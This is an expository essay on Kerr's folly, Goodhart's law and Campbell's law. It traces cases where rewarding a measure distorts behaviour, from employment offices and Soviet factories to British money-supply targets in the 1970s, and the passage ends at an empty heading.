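# Kerr's folly, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law: what happens when a measure is rewarded

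## Goals, measures and the problem as it was known before 1975

Kerr's folly, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are versions of the same broad observation. When an organisation or government ties rewards, policy or decisions to a measure, the measure tends to become a worse guide to what it stood for, and the work being measured may suffer too. The American management scholar Steven Kerr, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart and the American psychologist Donald Campbell, a specialist in research methods, each set out a version in the 1970s. They wrote for different readers and blamed different causes, though later writers have often treated the three versions as interchangeable.

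The problem can arise wherever someone who cannot watch the work has to rely on a number. In *Holding Accountability to Account*, Rothstein (2008) argued that goal distortion, gaming and corruption compromise performance incentives in schools. He also argued that the designers of these incentives had paid too little attention to similar experience in health care, job training, welfare administration and private business. Sociologists, management writers and students of Soviet industry had already described the problem in print by the late 1950s, mostly through cases and with little theory.

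### An employment office

The American sociologist Peter Blau, a founder of organisational sociology (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), began his career with a study of two government agencies. He published it in 1955 and revised it as *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1963). One of the agencies, a public employment office, provides an example of nearly every term needed for the later debate.

A *goal* is what the person or body in charge wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The office's goal was to find work for people who needed it. A supervisor cannot easily see whether a client has found a suitable job or whether the job will last, but she can see records. A *measure* is a recorded quantity that people take to show how far an organisation has met its goal. An employment office has at least two obvious measures, the number of interviews its staff hold and the number of clients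 they place in jobs. Both are *proxies*, because they stand in for the goal but are not identical with it. Placements are closer to the goal than interviews, but placing a client in a job that ends after a week still counts as a placement.

The trouble starts when the supervisor turns the measure into a *target*, which is a measure, or a level of it, that she tells or pays someone to reach. *Pressure* means any reward, penalty, policy or selection that someone applies according to a measure, such as a bonus, or a promotion for whoever has the best monthly figures.

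Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, drew on Blau's book to describe how staff responded to being rated. When supervisors rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did clients little good. When supervisors rated them by placements, they concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice Campbell calls by its trade name, "creaming".

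In the first case, an interviewer has to talk to the client and then contact employers who might have a vacancy. Counting interviews rewards only the first step. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, points out that if nobody contacts employers, the interviews produce nothing of value, however hard the staff work at them. The value of work depends on how people divide their effort between tasks as well as on how much effort they make, and a target can increase total effort while leading people to divide it badly.

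*Gaming* means raising the measure by acts that do not serve the goal. A five-minute interview that leads nowhere is gaming, and so is recording an interview that never happened. *Distortion* is the degree to which the acts that raise the measure differ from those that serve the goal. It depends on both the measure and the job. Distortion is large for interviews and smaller for placements, because each placement puts someone in a job. Some distortion remains even for placements, because the clerk earns the same credit for a client who would have found work without help as for one who would not.

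### Three outcomes under one name

Popular versions of the three laws tend to use "fails" or "stops working" for quite different things that can happen to a measure under pressure. Suppose an office holds 400 interviews a month and gets 80 people into suitable work, and its head then starts to pay staff for each interview. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Interviews a month | People in suitable work |
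|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 400 | 80 |
| Shared gain | 500 | 100 |
| Overstated gain | 500 | 85 |
| Reversal | 500 | 60 |

In a *shared gain*, the measure and the goal both rise. In an *overstated gain*, the measure rises more than the goal, which may improve a little or not at all. In a *reversal*, the measure rises and the goal falls. Changes in the goal are relative to what it would have been without the pressure, since an employment office may place more people simply because local firms are hiring.

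The sensible response depends on which of these has happened. An overstated gain misleads anyone who reads 500 interviews as a 25 per cent improvement, but the office is still slightly better off than before, and the scheme may be worth its cost. After a reversal, the office would do better to abolish the scheme. The middle column is the same in all three rows, so the head of the office cannot tell which case she is in from the measure she rewards, and she needs other evidence about the goal.

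Early writers did not always distinguish between these cases. Blau's definition of "dysfunction", which Austin quotes in the chapter *A Closer Look at Measurement Dysfunction*, includes consequences that move conditions away from a valued objective and those that merely interfere with reaching it. Only the first kind is a reversal. The software consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister use the word more narrowly in their foreword to Austin's book, for cases in which the measure goes up and performance on the goal gets worse. The employment office is hard to classify because Campbell reports useless interviews but gives no count of placements before and after, so it could be an overstated gain or a reversal.

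### Ridgway's three kinds of measurement

In 1956 V. F. Ridgway published a short paper, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. In it he gathered such cases and asked whether better measurement would cure them. According to Martin's summary, Ridgway thought quantitative measures were useful tools, but that managers relied on them too heavily and knew too little about their effects on behaviour.

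Ridgway began with organisations that used a single measure. In a public employment office, interviewers held fast interviews and placed very few applicants. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases to meet it, while more urgent and more difficult ones waited. Factory managers with a production quota likewise took customers' easy orders out of turn. Other production managers neglected repairs and maintenance while trying to set monthly output records.

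These cases differ more than they seem to. The interviewers produced a number that reflected little real output. The investigators did close eight cases, but they chose the wrong ones. In the maintenance case, the output was real but the damage came later, so the same conduct might look like a shared gain in the first month and prove to be a reversal by the end of the year. Conclusions about a target can therefore depend on how long one waits before judging it.

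The natural remedy is to measure more things, as the management writer Peter Drucker had recommended in 1954. He listed eight areas, including market standing, profitability, worker attitude and public responsibility. Ridgway objected that a list does not show how to weigh one item against another. If a manager can raise productivity by postponing staff training, she still has to judge for herself whether the organisation gains or loses overall.

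A composite measure supplies one. It multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

where each *m* is a measure and each *w* is the weight that management gives it. Ridgway saw an advantage in this. With separate measures, people under pressure in one area can find relief by letting another slide, and a composite weakens that motive because the neglect lowers the total. But the weights now have to be right. Suppose that the employment office gives one point for an interview and ten for a placement. A clerk who can hold eleven quick interviews in the time that one placement takes will still do better by holding interviews.

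Ridgway discussed two composite measures. The American Institute of Management used one to rank the managements of corporations, and he mentioned no harm from it, though the institute was outside the companies it ranked. The United States Air Force used another internally, and there he reported tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Two cases are too few to establish that the harm came from pressure on the people being measured rather than from the way the composite was calculated. Most of Ridgway's evidence likewise consists of instances from particular workplaces, without a comparison group. These instances show that targets can misdirect effort in many settings, but not how often this happens or how the losses compare with whatever extra effort the targets drew out. Ridgway ended by asking for more research.

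He also suggested that even where managers collect figures purely for information, with no reward attached, their staff have "probably interpreted" them "as definitions of the important aspects of that job or activity". Austin later built on this remark by separating motivational measurement, which managers intend to change what people do, from informational measurement, which they intend only to learn what is happening. The same number can serve either purpose. A report that a project is three weeks late can help a manager decide where to send more staff or who gets a raise. Her staff know this, and unless they trust her more than is usual in organisations, they will prepare for the second use whatever she has promised. If Austin is right, people respond to pressure they expect as well as pressure they already feel, and a manager cannot stop a measure from distorting behaviour just by announcing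 that nothing depends on it.

### Soviet production targets and the giant nail

The other body of early evidence came from Soviet industry, where planners set quantitative output targets for factories. Campbell took this evidence as a sign that the problem might be universal and owe little to American institutions. He relied on reviews by David Granick in 1954 and Joseph Berliner in 1957.

Campbell notes that the monetary value, total weight and number of items had all been useful measures of a factory's output before officials used them as targets. Each went wrong in a different way once officials judged factories by it. A factory judged by value would tool up for one product and make only that, because every change of tooling interrupted production. A factory judged by weight would make only its heaviest item, and one judged by the number of items would make whatever was easiest to produce.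 In all three cases, Campbell says, the country got too much of what nobody needed and too little of what it needed badly.

This goes beyond Ridgway's cases because the planners had three reasonable measures to choose from, and changing from one to another changed the distortion without removing it. The factories also need not have lied, and an honest auditor would have found no false figures, since the heavy goods existed and weighed what the managers said they weighed. False reporting, which an honest auditor could have caught, was a separate problem. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Fighting Pencil*, Soviet farmers who feared the state reported record yields during food shortages.

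Many people know this history as a story about one nail factory. Planners set its target by number, and it makes huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. They then change the target to weight, and it makes a few enormous nails, or only one. Campbell mentions nails only in brackets, to illustrate what a factory would do under each target, and he gives no factory name or date.

The single giant nail seems to come from a cartoon. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where volunteers check popular claims, quotes a memoir by the economist Paul Craig Roberts, who remembered a famous Soviet drawing of a factory manager receiving the Order of Lenin for exceeding his tonnage while two cranes held up one huge nail. The contributor also found a drawing that may be the one Roberts meant. In its translated caption, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official replies that this is irrelevant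 because they have fulfilled the plan. Another answer on the site quotes Myles Kelleher's book *Social Problems in a Free Society*, which places the cartoon in *Krokodil*, a popular satirical magazine sanctioned by the Soviet state. Kelleher also describes pinlike nails hypothetically, as what a factory would produce if numbers alone decided its success.

The tale of the single nail is therefore best read as satire on a real practice. Campbell's summary is evidence that factories shifted their output to whatever counted most towards the target, but not that any particular factory made one giant nail. The story also does not show how large the losses were.

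### The statements of the 1970s

By the early 1970s, then, the problem was familiar in several fields, and Campbell cited Blau, Ridgway and the Soviet literature within a few pages of one another. Those writers had left behind mainly cases and warnings. The next decade brought three attempts at a general statement:

- **Campbell, 1974 to 1979.** He presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, issued it as an occasional paper in December 1976 and published it again in 1979. His claim concerns social indicators that governments use to make decisions.
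- **Goodhart, 1975.** His remark concerns statistical regularities that a central bank tries to use for control.
- **Kerr, 1975.** His article concerns organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997. It did not come from Kerr, Goodhart or Campbell.

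## Kerr: the reward system produces the behaviour nobody wanted

Kerr published his argument in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1975 and revised it for executives twenty years later. Both versions start from the premise that people, like most other organisms, find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. Kerr (1995) notes in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* that psychologists of quite different schools would accept this premise. His own contribution was to argue that flattery, idleness and disobedience are usually rational responses to the rewards on offer, so managers should examine those rewards before blaming the character of their staff, as they are inclined to do.

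In the title, A is the behaviour that the rewards favour and B is the behaviour that the rewarder hopes for. Kerr uses "reward" broadly, so his examples include promotion, prestige, a larger budget, discharge from the army and freedom from lawsuits, as well as pay. Some of these rewards do not depend on a measure, so his folly covers more cases than the laws of Goodhart and Campbell. He also accepts that some people do good work without any formal reward, and says that the rewarder is then "only a fortunate bystander".

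Kerr claims that people do what brings rewards, and judges that the rewarder has made a mistake. Most of the later criticism concerns that judgement.

### Orphanages, counsellors, soldiers and doctors

Orphanages exist, in theory, to find good homes for children, but Kerr observed in 1975 that many of them set so many conditions for adoptive parents that few children ever left. The law required some of these conditions. But the number of children in residence often determined the orphanage's budget and staff size, and with them the director's standing among other directors. A director who cared about these things had good reason to make adoption difficult. Rules meant to find children good homes had become an obstacle to adoption. Kerr described this as *goal displacement*, the sociologists' term for pursuing a means to a goal in place of the goal itself.

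Paying for departures would not necessarily have helped, as Kerr showed with vocational rehabilitation, where counsellors find work for disabled people. Many American states gave counsellors credit for each client who stayed in any job for 60 days. The threshold was presumably meant to exclude jobs that ended after a week, and it did, but counsellors adjusted to it. They could put a client into an unsuitable job, wait two months, and then place him somewhere else for a second credit. Counsellors also competed for the more skilled clients and neglected the severely disabled, much as the staff in Blau's employment office had done.

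Kerr compares American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. He assumes, admitting some oversimplification, that an army wants to win and that most soldiers at the front want to get home alive. In the Second World War a soldier went home when the war was won, so disobedience that delayed victory also delayed his return. In Vietnam he went home when his tour of duty ended, whether or not his side was winning. Kerr adds that the army was far more likely to give a mutineer in Vietnam rest, on the assumption that he was exhausted, than to punish him. In his view the army was rewarding disobedience while hoping for obedience.

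This explanation has a gap. One soldier's obedience hardly affects when a war ends, so a soldier who cared only about his own survival could have left the fighting to others in either war. If rewards explain the difference, it must be mainly through what happened to soldiers who disobeyed. The two wars also differed in public support and in the kind of fighting, and Kerr cannot separate these influences from the terms of service.

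In Kerr's last case, a doctor can wrongly call a healthy person sick (a type 1 error, or false positive) or a sick person healthy (a type 2 error, or false negative). A doctor who misses an illness faces guilt, embarrassment and perhaps a malpractice suit. A false alarm is safer for the doctor and may bring in a regular customer. Kerr supported this in 1975 with a 1959 study by L. H. Garland, in which 14,867 chest films were read for signs of tuberculosis. There were 1,216 false positives and only 24 false negatives, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

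The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people who have a chest film do not have tuberculosis, so readers have many more chances to make a false positive than to miss a case. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the films came from people with active disease. The readers would then have missed 24 per cent of the sick and raised false alarms about 8 per cent of the healthy, which would suggest that they were too reluctant to diagnose. A patient whose disease is missed can also infect other people and die, while a second test can correct a false alarm. Even a doctor with no fear of lawsuits might prefer to err on the side of diagnosis. Kerr's account of the incentives is plausible, but the film counts do not show that the incentives caused the errors.

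### The polluter's calculation

The 1975 article also gives the hypothetical example of a company president who can either spend $11 million on equipment to keep the plant from poisoning fish in the river, or do nothing and break the law. If he does nothing, he has a one in ten chance of being caught, in which case the company pays a $1 million fine and has to buy the equipment anyway.

If *p* is the chance of being caught, then

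expected cost of defiance = *p* × ($1 million + $11 million) = $12 million × *p*

With *p* at 0.1 this comes to $1.2 million, about a ninth of the cost of obeying the law. Compliance is cheaper only when 12*p* is greater than 11, so the chance of being caught has to exceed 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If a government raised the fine instead and detection stayed at one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $99 million to make compliance cheaper.

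The example leaves out damage to the company's reputation and assumes there is only one chance of being caught. Even if inspectors came every year for ten years, with a one in ten chance of catching the company each time, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 65 per cent. The expected cost of defiance would then be about $7.8 million, still well below $11 million, and the company would have had the use of its money in the meantime. Kerr adds that the president's creditors and shareholders judge him on criteria unrelated to fish.

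Kerr treats both the polluter and the orphanage as examples of folly, but stronger incentives would help only with the polluter. The law punishes the right thing, but the penalty is far too small given the chance of being caught, so a larger fine or more inspectors would help. The orphanage's budget rewards the wrong thing, so a higher payment for each child would make the director even less willing to let children go.

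### Evidence from two companies

Kerr also had some data from inside organisations. He surveyed a manufacturer in the American Midwest whose managers were unhappy with how people behaved at work. Employees filled in a questionnaire called the "Expect Approval" scale, rating how much approval or disapproval various actions would bring, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval). His table compares two divisions and splits each by job level.

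Managers in Division A had complained of caution and flattery in the lower ranks. Between 31 and 37 per cent of employees in the lower and middle grades said they would win approval by going along with the majority, agreeing with the boss or staying on everyone's good side. In the lowest grades, people thought playing safe was about as likely to bring approval as disapproval. Only the senior grades gave answers that matched what top management said it wanted. Kerr concluded that management was getting the behaviour its subordinates believed it rewarded.

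The figures support a weaker conclusion. About two thirds of employees did not expect approval for conformity. The survey recorded what people expected their superiors to approve of, not who received rises or promotions. Kerr had no norms from other companies, so nobody could say whether 31 to 37 per cent was high. The smallest groups in the table had only 10 to 17 members, so one person's answer could move a percentage by between six and ten points. Kerr later explained that reviewers had disliked the manuscript's tone, and that he added "a bit of the great academic cure-all, data" as part of a compromise. He had reached his argument without the survey, which tests it only weakly.

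Kerr describes in detail the rules of his other company, a large insurer in the eastern United States. One division paid claims for surgery, and the firm judged its accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint from policyholders. Policyholders complained loudly when they were paid too little but tended to keep quiet when they were paid too much. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, but writing to ask would have made it harder to meet another standard, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

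The number of complaints was a poor proxy because it picked up only underpayments, so a clerk could improve her record by overpaying, without falsifying anything. Kerr does not say how much the firm lost through overpayments.

The same firm gave annual merit rises at three levels. At most two people in each section could be rated "outstanding" and receive 5 per cent. Nearly everyone else was rated "above average" and received 4 per cent. Workers whose negligence would have got them dismissed at many other companies received 3 per cent. Hard work therefore earned one extra percentage point, and many employees were indifferent to the difference.

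Kerr changed his mind about the effect of the weak merit scheme. In 1975 he argued that it kept the claims problem from being worse, because clerks who stood to gain so little from a good record had little reason to follow the rule about paying out. In 1995 he said the scheme had made the situation worse, although he kept the remark that employees tended to ignore the rule. The earlier reading fits his premise better, because if people respond to rewards in proportion to their attractiveness, a bad measure does little damage when the reward attached to it is small.

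Employees took the attendance rule seriously, since a worker who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole of the next rise. In Kerr's words, the firm was "hoping for performance, while rewarding attendance". It may not have got even attendance, because the rule counted occasions and not days. A ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one, and a worker close to a third absence could stay at home until the first was more than six months old. Employees with at least 20 years' service received tax-free sickness benefit of 90 per cent of salary. A later trial with teachers examined whether paying for attendance can also improve the work itself.

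### Why organisations do it

Kerr suggests four causes. One is a fascination with "objective" criteria. Managers look for simple, quantifiable standards, which Kerr thinks may work in the highly predictable parts of an organisation but are likely to produce goal displacement elsewhere. Another is too much emphasis on behaviour that is easy to see. Universities reward professors almost entirely for research because publications are more visible than good teaching, and professional basketball leagues draft the players who shoot because points are more visible than passes.

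The remaining causes are hypocrisy and a preference for morality or equity over efficiency. A hypocritical rewarder says he does not want the behaviour but is content to have it. Kerr suspected this of the manufacturer's managers, who complained about flattery but may have enjoyed it, and of politicians who kept the penalties for pollution low. He later gave the example of judges' election campaigns. In many American jurisdictions, defence attorneys pay for most of the campaigning and the law bars prosecutors from contributing, yet the candidates promise to be tough on crime. A rewarder who prefers equity knowingly gives up some efficiency for fairness. Keeping the same men in combat until the end of a war might win it sooner, but fixed tours spread the danger over more people.

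Kerr remarked that only the first two causes involve rewarding something unwanted, which narrows his claim a good deal. By his own account, the tours in Vietnam may have been fixed deliberately for the sake of fairness, and the small fine for pollution may have suited the people who set it, in which case neither was a mistake about rewards. The orphanage, the counsellors and the insurer's complaint count remain the best examples of folly in the strict sense, and all three depend on something an official could easily count.

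### Three remedies

The 1975 article considers three ways to bring the behaviour of staff into line with the goal:

- An organisation can *select* people who already share its goals, so that whatever they find rational is also what management wants. Kerr rejected this because reviews of selection methods gave little reason to think that employers could identify such people.
- It can *train* people, or socialise them, until they come to share its goals. He rejected this too, since the limited research on such programmes was discouraging.
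- It can *change the rewards*, and this is the remedy he recommended.

Kerr returned to the polluter example, arguing that the president would decide differently if he had to choose between spending the $11 million and facing an even chance of five years in prison.

Kerr rejected selection and training because of research from his day, so that part of his argument depends on whether the research still holds. His case for changing the rewards is also weaker than it seems. His examples show bad reward systems producing bad behaviour, but none reports what happened after an organisation replaced a bad system with a good one. The example of the rehabilitation counsellors, whose rewards already depended on placements, suggests that replacement can be difficult. Kerr also raised, but did not settle, the question of how strongly to reward a measure that captures only part of the goal. Economists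 later built formal models of this question.

### The 1995 update

When *Academy of Management Executive* reprinted the article as a classic, Kerr dropped the orphanages, the pollution example and the discussion of selection and training. He replaced the survey results with a short list of common follies. For example, firms hope for teamwork but reward individual effort, or hope to hear bad news early but reward people who report good news, whether or not it is true.

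A new case comes from Broward County, Florida, where the court appointed experts to examine elderly or disabled people who faced a hearing on their mental competence. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. The court-appointed attorney earned $325 if the client lost and $175 if the client won. Kerr reports that 570 of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, about 95 per cent, ended in a verdict of incapacity.

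The fees are indefensible, but the verdicts do not show what effect they had, because families may have applied to the court only when the incapacity was obvious. Kerr gives no rate for comparison, either from a county that paid a flat fee or from Broward after a change in the fees. Another of the new cases, on whistleblowers, is a prediction. American law let an employee who reported fraud collect up to 30 per cent of the amount, so Kerr argued that employees would gain by waiting for the fraud to grow, but he names nobody who did so.

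Kathy Dechant and Jack Veiga polled the journal's panel of executives in November 1994 to accompany the reprint. Ninety per cent of those who replied said that the folly was still common in American companies, and more than half thought it widespread in their own. They blamed old habits of thinking about rewards, a failure to see the organisation as a whole, and the pressure for short-term results. The poll was informal, and the published summary gives percentages without the number of replies. It shows that executives recognised Kerr's description, but it does not show that the rewards caused the behaviour they disliked. *Reward Systems*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, asks how far the original examples generalise, since some were peculiar to 1975.

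Kerr later ran management development at General Electric, and his advice became more specific. In *Organizational Rewards*, he tells companies to define the outcome they want, then work out how to measure it, and only then attach rewards. He warns of another insurer, one of the largest in the world, that had poor measures and tiny differences in pay. For years the measures did little harm because nobody cared about the rewards. The company then made the rewards more attractive without fixing the measures, and employees began to compete in damaging ways and manipulate their figures. Unlike the earlier examples, this one compares the same organisation over time, though Kerr tells it as an anecdote without any numbers.

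The later article is more optimistic about measurement than the original. Kerr now held that a company can measure anything it can define in operational terms, and can reward anything it can measure. At General Electric, staff imagined a party celebrating an initiative's success and described what their colleagues were now doing more or less of. They then checked whether the company measured that behaviour, and devised a measure if it did not. If a goal was still hard to measure, Kerr recommended asking colleagues, customers and suppliers whether the company had met it. This optimism seems to conflict with his earlier complaint about managers who are fascinated by objective criteria. The two positions are compatible if the new measures follow the goal closely, but Kerr assumes that careful definition will ensure this and does not show that it does.

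### When rewarding A may be wise

In the main reply to Kerr, *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) argued that modern organisations, including some that Kerr had called fouled up, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. In one of their examples, a police department's day-to-day goals may require officers to do a good deal of practical "social work", whatever the public thinks police are for. On this view, praising one thing and rewarding another can let an organisation pursue two goals that no single reward scheme could serve.

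The same reasoning applies to Kerr's professors. A university that needs both research and teaching can reward research with promotion, and rely on professional pride and encouragement for teaching. If it tried to reward teaching as strongly, it would need a way to measure it, and the obvious measures, such as high grades and contented students, are easy to produce without much learning. Hoping for good teaching may then be the better policy, even though some professors will neglect their students.

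Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, reached the related conclusion that an incomplete list of goals may direct and coordinate people with limited powers of reasoning better than a complete list does.

Kerr's claim about behaviour survives this objection, which in fact depends on it, because an organisation can use rewards to serve one goal and exhortation to serve another only if rewards do influence people. But a mismatch between the two is not necessarily a mistake. If a university rewards research and praises teaching, one has to ask whether its leaders know what the rewards are producing and would keep them if they did. The claims division's rewards probably are a mistake, since it is hard to think of a goal that overpaying policyholders would serve.

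The reply also has a weakness, because almost any bad reward system can be described as a subtle balance between goals. Boettger and Greer are most convincing when one can name the second goal, as with the police, and when something other than formal reward supports it. If a university's appeals for good teaching have no effect, the arrangement does not help students, even if it can be described as a wise balance.

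### Pay alone, and the question of character

In *On the folly of hoping for A*, Manzoni (2008) criticises how others used Kerr's work. Manzoni observes that Kerr encouraged organisations to align their rewards with the behaviour they want, and that much of the later literature on accounting and control then reduced the reward system to incentive pay. Researchers treated measurement and payment as enough to produce the desired behaviour, and lost interest in the other ways companies shape what people do. After reviewing work in economics and psychology, Manzoni suggests that intense alignment of incentives may be self-fulfilling and therefore counterproductive. The worry is roughly that staff may come to work only for money if their company treats them as though they already do.

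Much of this objection does not apply to Kerr, whose rewards were never only financial. The soldiers wanted to go home, and the orphanage director wanted standing among his peers. In the later article Kerr also recommends more use of rewards that cost nothing, such as inviting a team to present its ideas to senior management. But the objection does apply to his "fortunate bystander" argument, which treats the patriotic soldier and the conscientious employee as good luck that the rewarder did not cause and cannot count on. If heavy incentives can weaken that motivation, a manager has to count the loss against the new scheme. A reward for the wrong thing is still worth removing, but Kerr's preferred remedy, a stronger reward for the right thing, is less safe because it may do harm that his argument leaves out.

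In 2018 the *Journal of Management Inquiry* published two articles on the subject, one of them built around Kerr's own reflections after forty years. The other, *Further thoughts on Kerr's "Folly" and repeat offenses* (Wright, Stackman and colleagues, 2018), discusses character, integrity, hypocrisy and moral motivation, which Kerr had asked managers to set aside until they had looked at the rewards.

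There is a good case for considering blame and character as well as rewards. An act can be a rational response to a reward and still be wrong. A psychiatrist in Broward County who found a competent person incapacitated to earn another $200 would have done something wrong, whatever one thinks of the county's fees. The character of managers matters too. Kerr usually advises finding out what the organisation really rewards, on the assumption that managers will be surprised and will then change it. That works for managers who have made an honest mistake about a measure, but not for those who know that their subordinates flatter them and prefer it that way. Kerr's short discussion of hypocrisy offers no remedy for this. Rewards are still the first place to look, as he claims, because they are easier to inspect and change than anyone's character.

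Skaggs, Manz and colleagues (2018), in *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A*, extended the argument to organisations that punish the behaviour they most want. Kerr had already described a similar case in his advice to companies. When a firm cuts every department's budget by the same percentage, he notes, wasteful managers have plenty of waste to cut and office politicians have padded their budgets in advance, so the cut most hurts managers who ran their departments well.

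## Goodhart: a statistical relationship fails when it is used for control

Kerr's clerks and counsellors knew which number their employer counted and acted accordingly. Goodhart's case is less direct. In the early 1970s the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, followed a total made up mostly of bank deposits because it seemed to show where the economy was heading. Nobody paid companies or savers to raise that total, and probably few of them thought about it, yet it stopped being a reliable guide. Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, had foreseen part of the problem and later designed one of the controls meant to end it.

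### Why a central bank would watch the money supply

A *monetary aggregate* is the total amount of money in an economy, on some definition of money. The Bank of England's Deputy Governor described the two British versions in an April 1973 speech, *Does the money supply really matter?* M1, the narrow version, consisted of notes and coin held by the public plus the sterling current accounts of people and firms. M3 also included deposit accounts, foreign-currency accounts and the deposits of public bodies. The choice between them mattered, since in January 1973 M3 rose by more than 2 per cent while M1 fell.

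The *demand for money* is the amount of money that people and firms choose to hold. They need larger balances when they buy and sell more. They economise when interest rates are high, because money in a current account earns little or nothing. A simple version of the relationship is

log *M* = *a* + *b* log *Y* − *c r* + *u*

where *M* is money, *Y* is national income, *r* is the interest rate and *u* is whatever the equation misses. The relationship is stable if *a*, *b* and *c* stay the same from year to year and *u* stays small.

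A stable relationship would be very useful. Suppose that *b* is 1, interest rates are steady and the government wants national income to grow by 8 per cent. Money should then grow by 8 per cent too. If the monthly figures show it growing by 12 per cent, spending is probably rising faster than the government intended, and the Bank can find this out before the national income figures arrive. It can then slow the growth of money by raising interest rates, which discourages borrowing. This works because a bank that lends a company £1 million creates a deposit of £1 million, for the company or for whoever the company pays. The goal is low inflation and steady growth, and the monetary aggregate is a proxy that the authorities hope to control.

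The Bank's economists had found relationships of this kind for M3 in data from the 1960s. The Deputy Governor admitted in his speech that the relationships had not held in 1972.

### From lending ceilings to competition

For most of the 1960s the authorities had controlled bank credit by setting ceilings on lending. John Fforde, a senior official at the Bank of England, complained in a memorandum on 24 December 1970 that some lenders would soon have spent longer under ceilings than the Second World War lasted. The main high-street banks, known as clearing banks, also ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid and charged.

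Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that lending ceilings were badly suited to the British overdraft. A company with an agreed overdraft could draw on it at any time, so a bank could not be sure of staying under its ceiling. When companies expected tighter controls, they drew early, which pushed lending up. In 1969 the Treasury wanted figures for unused overdrafts. The heads of the clearing banks resisted because they suspected that the statistics would soon lead to controls on overdraft facilities as well, and Goodhart thinks they were right. They treated the request for information as a future target, much as Austin would later predict.

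The Bank announced a new system, Competition and Credit Control, in May 1971 and introduced it that September. It abolished both the ceilings and the cartel. The Bank would now influence credit through interest rates, dealings in government debt, and calls for "special deposits", sums that banks had to place with the Bank and could not lend.

Goodhart and two colleagues had suggested in 1969 that the Bank keep some power to limit the interest rates banks could offer on deposits. In February 1971 he also urged the Bank to concentrate on M1. He expected the reform to set off large movements of funds into and out of the deposits that only M3 included, and he expected these movements to mean little for the wider economy. The Bank's paper for the Treasury softened his advice about M1 and left out the power to limit deposit rates.

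The paper also explains why the Bank expected that removing the ceilings would have little effect on M3. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett had found in 1970 that imposing them had no statistically significant effect. But the cartel had been in force throughout the period they studied, so the data could not show what would happen when the ceilings and the cartel disappeared together.

### The surge in M3

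M3 grew by about 26 per cent in 1972. It grew by over 60 per cent in the two years from October 1971, according to *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money targets that draws on official papers. Some increase was to be expected because Edward Heath's government was pursuing rapid economic growth, but M3 rose far faster than the earlier relationships implied.

Goodhart traced much of the surprise to the gap between the rate at which banks lent and the rate they paid on deposits. Because the cartel had kept this gap constant, the Bank could not estimate its effect and left it out of the equations. After 1971 the banks bid for deposits and held down their lending rates to win business, so the gap narrowed and at times became negative.

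Suppose a company can borrow £1 million on its overdraft at 10 per cent and deposit it at 10.5 per cent. It makes £5,000 a year and M3 rises by £1 million, although the company has bought nothing. Officials called this the "merry-go-round". A call for special deposits, meant to restrain the banks, left them short of funds, so they bid harder for deposits and the borrowing became still more profitable.

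The merry-go-round explained only part of the rise in M3. The Deputy Governor cited a banker's estimate that put it at about £600 million, a little over 2 per cent of M3, while M3 rose by 26 per cent. He also mentioned business that the banks were winning back after the ceilings had driven it elsewhere, investors who put money temporarily into the new kinds of deposit, and firms that drew on their overdrafts for fear of new restrictions. These people were seeking profit or safety and raised M3 as a by-product, unlike a counsellor who games a placement count.

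In November 1973 Heath wanted a way to slow monetary growth without raising interest rates. Goodhart proposed penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too much, and the scheme became known as the "corset". He now says he wrote the proposal "in a deeply cynical spirit", though he remains proud of it. Governments used the corset for most of the period until June 1980.

### The public targets

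Britain had no public target for the money supply during this period. Treasury officials had listed their objections to one in October 1970, including that they knew too little about how money and the economy affected each other to choose a sensible figure. *The long road to 1981* shows that they came to accept targets mainly because financial markets cared about them. One Bank director also hoped that a target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck" and restrain public spending.

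In July 1976 the Chancellor, Denis Healey, said that the money supply should grow by about 12 per cent that year. He meant this as a forecast or guideline, but the markets began to treat it as a target. In December, as Britain negotiated a loan from the International Monetary Fund, he gave a range of 9 to 13 per cent for growth in sterling M3, which is M3 without the foreign-currency accounts.

Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, put sterling M3 at the centre of its policy against inflation. The target range for its growth was 7 to 11 per cent. Sterling M3 grew by 9.6 per cent over the first target period, from June 1979 to April 1980, and by 19.1 per cent over the next, from February 1980 to April 1981. One cause of the overshoot was the end of the corset, because lending that it had pushed out of the banks returned to the figures.

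Sterling M3 seemed to give the wrong reading, which was a more serious problem than the authorities' failure to control it. It was growing as if policy were far too loose, while the economy was in a deep recession and the exchange rate was very high. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans, whom Thatcher's economic adviser helped to bring in, studied British policy and concluded that it had been too tight. A columnist joked in The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) that the figure would become "as good as gold" because the latest target for sterling M3 was so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it.

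### The sentence of 1975

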